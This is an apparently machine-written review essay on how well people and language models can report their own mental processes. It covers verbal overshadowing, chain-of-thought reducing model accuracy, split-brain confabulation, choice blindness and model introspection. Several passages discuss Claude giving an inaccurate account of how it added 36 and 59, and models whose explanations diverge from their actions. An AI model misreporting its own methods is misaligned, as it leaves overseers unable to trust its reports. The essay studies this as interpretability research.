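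The children who counted aloud from the larger number but said they had started from one are harder to explain. They must have attended to the numbers they were saying, and they answered straight away. They may have taken "How did you do it?" as a request for a general description. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may then put together an answer from whatever they can recall instead of retrieving one particular attempt. A child who had been counting from one for months could easily describe her usual method. "Which number did you say first?" would have been a fairer test of whether she remembered.

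The unreported shortcut is a more serious test of the theory, because a child presumably has to attend to both 8s in 14 + 8 − 8 to see that they cancel out. The theory could still hold if the child attended too briefly to remember doing so, but if the only evidence for that is the child's failure to report the shortcut, the theory can never be wrong. Eye movements would provide independent evidence. If children looked back and forth between the two 8s, ignored the 14 until they answered, and then said that they had added and subtracted, attention would not be enough to make a report accurate.

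Ericsson and Simon also think that details make a report more convincing. Someone could agree that they broke a problem into smaller goals without remembering anything, but it is much harder to explain how they could name particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence unless they remembered them. By this standard, choosing "remembered" or "worked out" from a list is weak evidence, and instructions like Kirk and Ashcraft's could easily influence the choice. A report such as "I took 30 from 45 and added 1" is much stronger evidence, because a researcher can check it against the child's errors and response times.

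An adult adding 36 and 59 usually needs a few seconds, so she probably notices some of the intermediate numbers. If she says she added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, a researcher could ask which numbers came to mind and then give her many sums like 36 + 59 and 37 + 58. Carrying takes the same steps in both, since the ones add up to 15 and the tens, with the carry, add up to 9. Rounding is easier in the first, because 59 is only one less than 60. If she described carrying every time but was reliably quicker when one of the numbers ended in 9, she would probably be rounding on at least some of those sums. The researcher would also need to check that she isn't simply quicker at 6 + 9 than at 7 + 8.

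## Does describing a skill make performance worse?

Asking people how they did a task can change how well they do it next. Psychologists have studied this most closely with faces. Someone who describes a criminal's face may then be worse at picking him out of a lineup, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. Other experiments suggest that describing a golf stroke or a wine can have a similar effect.

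### The bank robber

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported the effect in 1990. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

1. Everyone watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery.
2. They spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task.
3. Some of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face in as much detail as they could, while the others did a different verbal task.
4. They all tried to pick out the robber from photographs of eight men who fitted the same description.

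About 64% of the people who had not described the robber chose correctly. The figure was about 25 percentage points lower among those who had. This was surprising, because recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later.

Some later studies found a much smaller effect or none. In a *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues had more than 20 laboratories repeat the experiment following a plan fixed in advance. When people described the robber straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes for the lineup, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. The gap was 16 points when they waited first and described him just before the lineup.

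People who describe the robber immediately have a fresher memory, and their description has 20 minutes to fade before the lineup. Both differences may matter. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which describing did more harm when it came after a long gap and less when it came before one. Describing can even help. People who see a series of faces later recognize those they described immediately better than those after which they counted backwards.

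Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, varied the two gaps separately. They tested 509 children and adults with one of three timings: no delay, a day between the video and the description, or a day between the description and the lineup. Of those who described the man, 39% identified him, compared with 63.9% of those who didn't. The researchers found no link between delay and accuracy, but with only about 170 people for each timing, the experiment could easily have missed a 12-point change like the one in the replication.

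### Worse memory or more caution?

If every lineup contains the culprit, it is hard to tell whether people miss him because they have become worse at distinguishing him from the other men or because they are less willing to choose anyone. Researchers can separate these explanations by also using lineups without him. More cautious people should choose innocent men less often, whereas a worse memory alone should not have that effect.

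Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, tested whether describing a thief affects how well people identify him later. They studied 2,000 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 60 or over. Everyone watched a man steal a handbag from a parked car, solved anagrams for 20 minutes, and then spent five minutes either describing the thief or listing capital cities. They then looked at a lineup of six faces. Among the younger adults, describing the thief reduced correct identifications from 60% to 44%. It also reduced the share who chose someone from a lineup without the thief, from 34% to 19%. The older adults did worse overall but showed the same pattern.

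A simple calculation shows how the two changes fit together. Let *H* be the share of people who identify the culprit, and *F* the chance that they choose a particular innocent face. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d*′ means that people distinguish the culprit better, and a higher *c* means that they are more cautious. For the younger adults, *H* fell from 0.604 to 0.440 and *F* from 0.056 to 0.031. So *d*′ fell only from 1.85 to 1.71, while *c* rose from 0.66 to 1.01. This treats each face as a separate decision, which is a simplification. The analysis by Holdstock and colleagues, which also used people's confidence ratings, found no significant loss of ability to distinguish the thief in either age group.

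However, Wilson and colleagues had earlier found such a loss with the original robbery video, when people described the robber after 20 minutes. They found none when people described him straight away, perhaps because the immediate descriptions contained more details that set him apart from the other men. Each study used one video of a different criminal, so the faces may explain why the results differ. Caution probably explains some of the original effect, but it doesn't explain the loss Wilson and colleagues found.

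### Golf, pressure and wine

In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson looked for the same effect in a physical skill. They had 80 golfers practise an unusual putt until they reached a set standard. Some then described in detail how they had putted, while others did an unrelated verbal task. When the golfers putted again, the more skilled ones who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts to reach the standard as those who had not. Describing made no significant difference to the less skilled golfers.

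Even the more skilled golfers were intermediate players, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. It also hasn't replicated cleanly. In 2013, Guillaume Chauvel and colleagues taught 80 non-golfers to putt, under conditions that produced either many errors or few. Describing the experience made their putting worse overall, especially among those who had learned with many errors. Those learners had probably relied more on conscious rules, so the harm was greatest where the skill was least automatic. This fits poorly with the idea that describing a skill mainly disrupts a practised routine.

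Sian Beilock and colleagues studied how attending to a movement affects performance, in experiments published in 2002 with about 20 people in each. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to monitor their swing and say "stop" as it ended than when they had to listen for a tone. Experienced football players also dribbled worse with their better foot when they attended to it than when they listened for a tone. They did better with their weaker foot when they attended to it, as novices did with either foot. Monitoring therefore wasn't simply the more distracting task, because then it should have done more harm with both feet. Skilled players usually pay little attention to individual movements, which may also be why experienced golfers remember so little about a particular putt. These experiments tested attention rather than description, since the golfers only had to say "stop",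 not explain their swing.

In 1992, Richard Masters tested the effect of learning from rules by teaching 40 beginners to putt. Some read coaching instructions, while others received none and had to call out random letters as they putted, which left them little chance to work out rules of their own. Once they had practised 400 putts, he put them under pressure by offering money and having an expert evaluate them. The people who had called out letters kept improving, but those who had read the instructions did not.

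The groups had only about eight people each, and Masters let the letter group stop calling out letters in the pressure session. That group may have improved because its task had become easier. In 1996, Lew Hardy and colleagues kept the letter task going and still found an advantage for the letter group. In 1998, Jim Bright and Olga Freedman found that advantage only when the letter task stopped. The evidence that knowing rules makes people worse under pressure is therefore mixed.

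Research on the advice to think about the golf club rather than the arms has a related problem. In 2024, Brad McKay and colleagues reviewed that much larger literature and concluded that selective publication could explain much of the advice's apparent benefit. Small experiments on attention and skill deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler's 1996 experiment with wine suggests that the harm from describing something depends on whether a person can describe it as well as they can perceive it. They compared people who rarely drank wine, regular drinkers with no training, and trained experts. Each person tasted a red wine, either described it or did an unrelated task, and then tried to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine made only the untrained regular drinkers worse at recognizing it. Presumably, they could taste differences they had no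 words for, whereas the experts had the words and the novices could taste fewer differences.

The same researchers later trained people to recognize mushrooms. Describing a mushroom harmed recognition in people who had practised telling mushrooms apart by sight, but not in people who had learned facts and terms about them. If golf works the same way, a coach who describes putting every day should suffer less than an equally good player who never teaches. Flegal and Anderson's data can't show whether this is true, because they grouped golfers by how well they putted, not by how well they could explain it.

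### What describing might change

Dehon and colleagues set out three explanations of the effect on faces. They predict different results.

| What describing changes | When it should do harm | What should happen without the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| The memory: people rely on their inaccurate description | When the description is poor | More wrong choices |
| The processing: people attend to separate features instead of the whole face | Whatever the quality of the description | More wrong choices |
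| The threshold: people need more certainty before choosing | When they can decline to choose | Fewer wrong choices |

Some experiments seem to favour the second explanation. Describing a different face, such as a parent's, can also make people worse at recognizing the criminal, even though it should not give them a false description of him. Several studies also found no link between how accurately people described a face and how well they recognized it.

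In *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015) used a small neural network to argue that the first explanation can account for these findings too. They made 64 simple faces by combining four kinds each of eyes, noses and mouths. The network had only two words for each feature, so "drooping eyes" covered both large and small drooping eyes, and a full description fitted eight different faces. They trained the network on half of the faces, then tested whether it could distinguish those from the other half.

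The network stored pictures and words in the same set of 20 units, so activating a description also changed how it represented the next face. Without a description, it classified 65% of faces correctly as old or new, which the researchers had matched to human performance. When they activated words that fitted both old and new faces, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Words for an irrelevant face had the same effect. When the words fitted only the old faces, accuracy was 66%.

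The result depended on whether a description distinguished the old face from the new one, so more accurate descriptions did not always help. A description that was entirely right about both faces gave 50%, while one that was one-third right about the old face and entirely wrong about the new one gave 62%. This would explain why studies that score only how well a description fits the criminal often find no link between that score and recognition.

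The model explains caution less well. When the description fitted both old and new faces, all five versions of the network scored 50%, with no measurable variation. A network would get this score by calling every face old, and the researchers report that a fitting description made new faces seem more familiar. The model therefore seems to predict more false identifications, whereas Holdstock and colleagues found fewer. The model shows that the effect of describing an unrelated face can be explained without changes in processing, but it doesn't show that people work the same way.

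Evidence from a task that doesn't require memory would help, because any harm from describing couldn't come from the description replacing a memory. In *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022), 102 students worked in pairs, describing faces to each other to decide whether they were looking at the same person. Before and after, each student compared photographs side by side. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures how well people distinguish faces, so more cautious answering does not explain the fall. A shift in attention towards separate features could explain it, but the students may just have been tired, and the study had no group that skipped the conversation to rule this out.

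Caution can't explain the golf results either, since a golfer has to attempt the putt. Flegal and Anderson proposed that recalling a movement in words makes declarative memory compete with procedural memory. Beilock proposed that attention breaks a practised routine back into steps, which would harm putting only while the golfer attends to those steps. On Flegal and Anderson's account, the harm should continue after the golfer has finished describing the movement. Giving golfers a distracting task after they describe their putting might distinguish the two accounts, because it should stop them from monitoring the next putt without removing the competition in memory.

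### The same tasks for language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether tasks on which verbal thinking harms people would also show harm from written reasoning in language models. They adapted six human experiments and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first. The results for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, were:

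| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction (one of three sets) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judging when water in a tilted cup reaches the rim | 38% correct | 40% correct |
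| Choosing the best apartment (easiest set) | 80% correct | 87% correct |

The grammar task was a large version of Reber's, with 4,400 problems that each gave the model 15 legal strings and asked it to judge a new one. OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1-preview, got 57.7% right on a sample of 440 problems, while GPT-4o got 94.0% when it answered directly. That 36.3-point gap is the largest on the task, but it compares two different models. Better evidence that reasoning hurt performance is that GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such fall.

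For the face task, the researchers generated 500 problems in which the model saw a face and picked the same person from five new images, all sharing attributes such as age group, eye colour and hair type. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, though the difference was not significant for one of them. This looks like verbal overshadowing, but the models still had the original image in context, whereas a human witness has to remember the robber. The drop therefore did not come from a description replacing a stored memory, which is the first explanation proposed for the human effect.

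The third task shows more clearly how reasoning can mislead. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles from feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it soon got all ten right. When it reasoned first, it settled at about eight, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. Strong instructions to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the model could use the right method while reasoning, although reasoning led it to the wrong one by default.

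The human pattern did not carry over to the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for each. The people who struggled to spot contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models have been trained on a great deal of it. The water task helps people who imagine tilting the cup, which models probably can't do in the same way. The apartment task overloads human memory with facts, but a model has all the facts in its context. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them, for example by giving logicians the contradiction task. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were exceptions, as they got worse at spotting contradictions on the two larger sets when they reasoned first.

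The researchers compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier work on written reasoning to check that they had done better than choosing tasks at random. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 earlier results had a larger average drop. This comparison overstates how certain the conclusion is, because the 50 results came from only six tasks, and results from different models on the same task are not independent. Three of the six tasks did not show the predicted drop consistently, so the human literature was useful for finding possible problems but did not reliably predict the result on any particular task.

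### What newer reasoning models do

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained many models to reason before they answer, and users can switch the reasoning off in some of them, which allows a fairer comparison within one model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks that involve the individual characters in a string. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks where its scores were already close to perfect. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored over 99% on two tasks, but it always reasons, so its scores don't show that reasoning helped.

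*BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped with some categories of common-sense questions and hurt with others. The extra reasoning helped when a question depended on what a speaker meant, because the first, literal reading was often wrong. It sometimes hurt on simple physics questions, where the model's first answer was right but further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

Accuracy depends on how much a model reasons, as well as on whether it reasons at all. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy usually rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls. The fall alone doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because difficult questions could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence that length itself can cause errors.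 It tested models on questions about what other people believe, and limiting the length of the reasoning reduced some of the failures even though the questions stayed the same.

These results suggest that reasoning can still lower accuracy in newer models, but not that the cause resembles verbal overshadowing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two other explanations for failures of long reasoning: errors accumulate over many steps, and the model can't attend to all the information it needs. Both could apply even when the task is easy to put into words. A better test of the human analogy would vary how easy the material is to describe while keeping the reasoning equally long. If the analogy holds, reasoning should lower accuracy more for similar faces than for faces with an obvious difference, such as a scar.

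*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer follow-up to the grammar experiment. Implicit bias tests measure associations, such as between a social group and a type of job, which a model may have learned from patterns in its training text. If reasoning makes a model rely less on such patterns, it should lower accuracy on grammar tests but also bring a welcome reduction in measured bias. Reasoning reduced bias by up to 91% in some settings, although the study also found limits to this explanation.

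### Explaining after the answer

The tests on models looked at reasoning that comes before an answer. An explanation that comes afterwards can't make the answer less accurate, because the model has already produced it. For example, Claude's mistaken account of carrying the 1 could not have affected its answer of 95, which came first.

The order matters for people too. In the human experiment on contradictions, people judged pairs of statements less accurately when they first explained how both could be true than when they judged first and explained later. In the vehicle experiment, the results for people and models look alike, but the procedures were different. The human participants explained each label after they received feedback, so explaining could affect only their later answers, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models reason before each prediction.

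An explanation can still affect a model's later answers because it becomes part of the context for the next question, much as a golfer might describe one putt before taking another. A request to "answer, then explain" is in the context from the start, so it might change even the first answer. To measure these effects, researchers could give the same model a series of problems under three conditions: answers alone, an explanation after each answer, and reasoning before each answer. If explaining afterwards does harm, accuracy should be normal on the first problem and fall on later ones. The researchers would also need a condition with unrelated text of the same length after each answer, because a longer conversation might lower accuracy regardless of its content.

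## Does a separate system in the brain produce our explanations?

People often explain an action only after doing it, as Claude described its method after giving the answer 95. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga holds that a process in the left half of the brain, which he calls the interpreter, makes up explanations for behaviour whose causes it has no access to. His main evidence comes from a few people whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains.

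### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. In an example from UC Santa Barbara, a patient who can't name a comb in their left hand will still run it through their hair when told to use it.

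In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe how they showed words to one hemisphere of P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976. He sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the middle. A projector flashed a word to the left or right of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes to it. A word on the left therefore reached only his right hemisphere, which could no longer pass it across the corpus callosum.

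In their best-known trial, Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then had him choose matching pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (quoted in W. W. Norton's *2.8 The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization*). His left hemisphere had information about the claw and could see his left hand pointing to the shovel, and his explanation fits both but leaves out the snow.

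If Gazzaniga is right, patients in this position should usually give a reason instead of saying "I don't know", and the reason should fit whatever information reached the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere should also be worse than the left at working out causes. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a simpler experiment in which Gazzaniga and Charlotte Smylie showed patients a saucepan followed by water. Patients could infer boiling water when the pictures went to the left hemisphere, but Gazzaniga and Smylie reported that the right hemisphere could not make such inferences.

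In 2000, George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga tested split-brain patients on a guessing game. Suppose a shape appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. Someone who looks for a pattern tends to guess "top" on about 80% of trials, and will be right only about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The patients' right hemispheres tended to choose the more frequent option every time, while their left hemispheres tended to match their guesses to the frequencies, as one would expect if the left hemisphere looks for explanations even where there are none. But Miller and a colleague later found that the right hemisphere also matched the frequencies when the task used faces, which it is good at recognizing. Looking for patterns may depend on the material as well as the hemisphere.

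Split-brain patients don't always invent a story when they lack information. They often say they saw nothing when a picture appears on the left, and P.S. could not name the words that LeDoux and colleagues flashed to his right hemisphere. Unlike "What did you see?", the question "Why did you choose the shovel?" implies that there was a reason. Counting how often patients invent a reason and how often they admit that they don't know would test the hypothesis better than one memorable answer.

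The evidence also comes from very few people. According to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, countless studies have relied on "a dozen or so" patients. P.S. was unusual even among them, because his right hemisphere understood speech and could spell answers with Scrabble letters. When researchers directed a question about his ideal job to that hemisphere, he spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does.

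### How divided are split-brain patients?

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic description in 2017 with a patient whose perception, but not his responses, seemed divided. Wherever something appeared in his visual field, he could report its presence and location by speech or with either hand. He matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right, but it made no difference which hand he used.

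Critics accepted that some information passes between the hemispheres but disagreed about how. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review with authors from both sides of the dispute, discusses three possible routes. Deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry information. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other's behaviour, such as a tiny eye movement towards the picture. In one experiment, a patient guessed aloud at a number that only his right hemisphere had received, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he said the right number.

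de Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not settle whether these patients have one conscious mind or two. They also suggested that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify it. A later experiment, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that one patient's automatic comparisons of shapes seemed divided, but his deliberate ones seemed unified. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, from 2026, proposes instead that the patients' unity is only apparent.

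The interpreter hypothesis requires that the speaking hemisphere lacked the relevant information on a given trial, but not that the patient has two minds. Another of Gazzaniga's examples shows why it's necessary to check what information that hemisphere had. He flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The left hemisphere mainly controls that hand, so either it had received some information about "smile" or the right hemisphere had helped with the drawing.

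In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four patients from a newer group. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three but left about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, BT. The researchers touched a patient's finger out of sight and asked for the matching place on the same or the other hand. They also had patients name objects by touch. The table gives correct answers out of total trials.

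| Patient | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Naming, right hand | Naming, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (part left intact) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| NR | 7/8 | 3/8 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| TJ | 26/26 | 4/30 | 6/6 | 0/1 |
| LJ | 3/4 | 0/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Bekir and colleagues interpret these results as supporting the classic description and as evidence against Pinto's. TJ's touch results are convincing because she had many trials and never made a mistake when the same hand responded. NR's naming results are less clear. The researchers used five objects and so set chance at 20%, which meant that three correct out of five just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). But a person who doesn't know which five objects to expect would hardly ever name one by luck, so some information from NR's left hand may well have reached his speech.

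TJ also gave a possible example of the interpreter. She couldn't copy simple patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues call this an anecdote, and it rests on two attempts with the right hand. Poor vision was also a reasonable guess for someone who suddenly couldn't arrange blocks.

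BT's results surprised the researchers, who had expected his hemispheres to share visual but not tactile information. They tested him about six years after surgery, so his brain may have had time to reorganize around the remaining fibres. Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also indicate that a small remnant can keep the hemispheres working together. It is therefore risky to infer that information cannot cross a pathway just because most of it is missing.

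### Confabulation after other kinds of damage

Confabulation, a false account given sincerely, also occurs in people with an intact corpus callosum. Korsakoff's syndrome damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deep brain structures that are important for memory. A patient who spent yesterday in hospital may describe a day at work. Such stories are most common early in the illness and often fade, although the amnesia remains. Patients with damage like H.M.'s also forget their days but rarely confabulate, so memory loss is not enough to cause confabulation.

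The most persistent confabulation usually follows damage to the underside of the frontal lobes or areas connected to it. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. She had a real memory but had lost track of when it applied. Schnider and colleagues tested this by showing patients a series of pictures and asking them to identify any that repeated. They then ran the test again with the same pictures and asked patients to identify only repeats within the new series. Unlike other amnesic patients, those who confabulated made many more false identifications the second time. They seemed unable to check whether a memory belonged to the present.

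Ordinary forgetting can produce milder errors of the same kind. Michael Kopelman found in 1987 that healthy people who tried to recall a story after a week made mistakes similar to those that patients made much sooner. General knowledge and a weak memory may therefore be enough to fill a gap, without a special system for producing explanations.

The most familiar cases of denial of paralysis follow a stroke in the right hemisphere that paralyses the left arm. A patient asked to raise the arm may say that she has done so, or that she is too tired. In 2019, Valentina Pacella and colleagues studied the brain damage of 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes and linked denial to lost connections in networks for movement, attention and emotion.

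*The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* proposes that right-hemisphere damage disconnects that hemisphere from the left-hemisphere interpreter. This could explain why a patient doesn't feel that her paralysed arm has failed to move. But she can still look at the arm, and the doctor can point out that it is lying on the bed, so if she continues to deny the paralysis, she must also be failing to revise a belief that the evidence contradicts. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* proposes that the left hemisphere reduces uncertainty by producing explanations, while the right hemisphere resolves inconsistencies. If so, a right-hemisphere stroke would leave the patient able to produce explanations but impair her ability to notice and correct the ones that conflict with the evidence.

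However, doctors usually detect denial by talking to patients, which is often impossible when a left-hemisphere stroke has damaged language. Picture-based tests have detected denial after such strokes more often than interviews had, so the difference between the hemispheres may be smaller than it looks.

Both disorders are stronger evidence for a failed check than for a specialized explaining system. The patients must be able to construct an explanation, but ordinary language and general knowledge might be enough to do that. A patient who still spoke normally and could explain other people's actions, but could no longer explain their own, would be much better evidence of a separate system for explaining oneself.

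### Guessing one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

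In another study, people memorized pairs of words and then named an example of a product. Those who had learned pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorizing related pairs raised the rate of expected answers from roughly 10% to 20%. People usually gave reasons other than the word pairs for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mother using it.

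Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer such reasons from shared beliefs about what usually affects a judgement. To test this, they described several of their experiments to observers who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in that situation. The observers' guesses were very similar to the participants' reports. If participants had been observing the real causes, they should have known something that the observers did not.

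Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this more closely the same year. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied five details, including her grades, her attractiveness and whether she had spilled coffee in the interview. Participants accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but were mostly wrong about the other qualities. Observers who had only heard about the details made similar guesses about what influenced each rating, and they were right about intelligence too, so participants could have been accurate without any special access to their own thinking.

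The agreement alone doesn't prove that participants were guessing, because an observer can correctly guess what a participant actually knows. Cases where both make the same mistake are stronger evidence. But Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers had measured mistakes unfairly. The researchers found the effect of spilled coffee by comparing groups, while each participant saw only one version of the file. A participant could be right that the coffee had not affected her rating even if it had changed the group's average.

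The shoppers in the stocking study probably examined the pairs from left to right, and the last pair may have seemed slightly softer because they had touched it most recently. A shopper who said "these felt softer" would then have reported her thought correctly without knowing why she had it. Ericsson and Simon make a similar distinction between reporting what one attended to and inferring a cause. The study shows that shoppers didn't know about the effect of position, but it doesn't show that they misreported their thoughts.

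### Defending a choice that one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005 that avoided comparing groups, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. For three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

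People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included everyone who later said they had suspected something. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't have been the reason. People explained the swapped photographs about as confidently and in as much detail as the others, so their confidence was not a useful sign of accuracy.

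The explanations that mention earrings are good evidence that people can sincerely invent a reason for a choice. They are weaker evidence about how people explain choices that nobody has tampered with. Seeing the wrong photograph may have replaced the person's memory of the woman they chose, and some reasons, such as "she has a nice smile", could have been true of both women.

In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure, but sometimes had an interviewer help people go back over the moment of choosing in detail before asking them to justify their choice. People noticed about 80% of the swaps after this interview, compared with 33% without it. The details of the choice were evidently available to many people who would otherwise have missed the swap. No interview about the claw could have helped P.S. in this way, because the snow scene had never reached his speaking hemisphere.

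### Is there a computational split brain?

Zhang's term "computational split-brain syndrome" suggests a comparison with patients like P.S., but the models failed in the opposite way. They explained correctly how to compare decimals and then compared them wrongly, whereas P.S. made the right choice and gave the wrong reason. Zhang also likens the models to patients who can describe actions they cannot perform, which sounds more like apraxia. Claude is closer to P.S. in one example, where it added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it did so.

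Even so, the cause may be different. The speaking hemisphere of a split-brain patient lacks information because a surgeon cut the pathway that would have carried it. In a language model, later forward passes can use intermediate values from earlier ones. The main exception is the last layer, whose results reach later passes only through the output token. In Claude's attribution graph, the features for adding 6 and 9 fed other features before the answer, so at least some were in earlier layers, and the explanation could have drawn on them.

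To show that a model had the equivalent of a cut, researchers would first have to establish that it contained information about its method when it produced the answer. They would then change the method while keeping the visible text the same, and check whether the explanation changed. If it stayed the same, the explanation did not use the information, but the model might still be able to use it. If training the model to report its method also failed, but supplying the missing values directly to the later passes made the reports accurate, researchers could reasonably attribute the failure to a missing pathway.

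Reading the information out with another program would establish only the first step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss a tool that is a separate explaining system. One copy of a model learns to turn an internal state into English, and another learns to rebuild the state from that text. Šekrst and Geld point out that the text may contain enough clues to rebuild the state and still misdescribe its role. Changing the state and observing the model's answer is a better test, because the result does not depend on the explanation.

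Blocking a single pathway would not be enough either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models use several pathways at once and that another can take over when researchers remove one. BT's remaining centimetre shows how much a small connection can carry. Barez and colleagues also suggest that, even without a cut, a short step-by-step account has to leave out most of what happens in parallel. This could explain why Claude's explanation left out its estimate of the sum, but not why it included a carry that neither path seems to have used.

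Opposite failures in different tasks don't show that separate systems handle acting and explaining. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on two technical jobs. When the models chose settings for a compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, their rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they tuned the settings used to train another model, their success rate was 30 points lower than their explanation rate. But the causes are harder to observe in the compiler job, and the explanations were about why the settings worked, not how the language model had chosen them. A model could get such an explanation wrong without having a separate system for explaining, just as a mechanic can fix an engine but be wrong about the fault.

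Nobody, including Zhang, seems to have shown that a model misreports its method because a pathway is missing. On the evidence so far, Claude is more like the shoppers who gave plausible reasons for choosing stockings than like P.S., whose speaking hemisphere never received the picture of the snow. Researchers can test for a working pathway more directly by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detects anything unusual.

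## Do language models have any access to how they reach an answer?

Claude's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59 has two possible explanations. The process that did the sum may have no link to the process that produces explanations. In that case, no question could get a true answer, and developers would have to build a link or stop relying on what models say about themselves. Alternatively, a link may exist, but Claude described the method taught in school because that is what usually follows such a question in its training text. A better question or a little training might then be enough to get a true answer.

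A language model has introspective access to how it reaches an answer if its report of the process would change when the process did. An accurate report isn't enough to establish this. For example, a model that describes itself as a neural network is right, but it learned that description in training and would give it however it reached its answers.

A model might report a concept that is active in its network ("bread"), a disposition ("I prefer quiet washing machines"), or a method ("I estimated the total and then worked out the last digit"). Even if one kind of report is linked to what happens inside the model, the others may not be. Someone doing a sum can notice that the number 15 came to mind without knowing what brought it there. Most of the research so far is about concepts.

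### Injecting a concept

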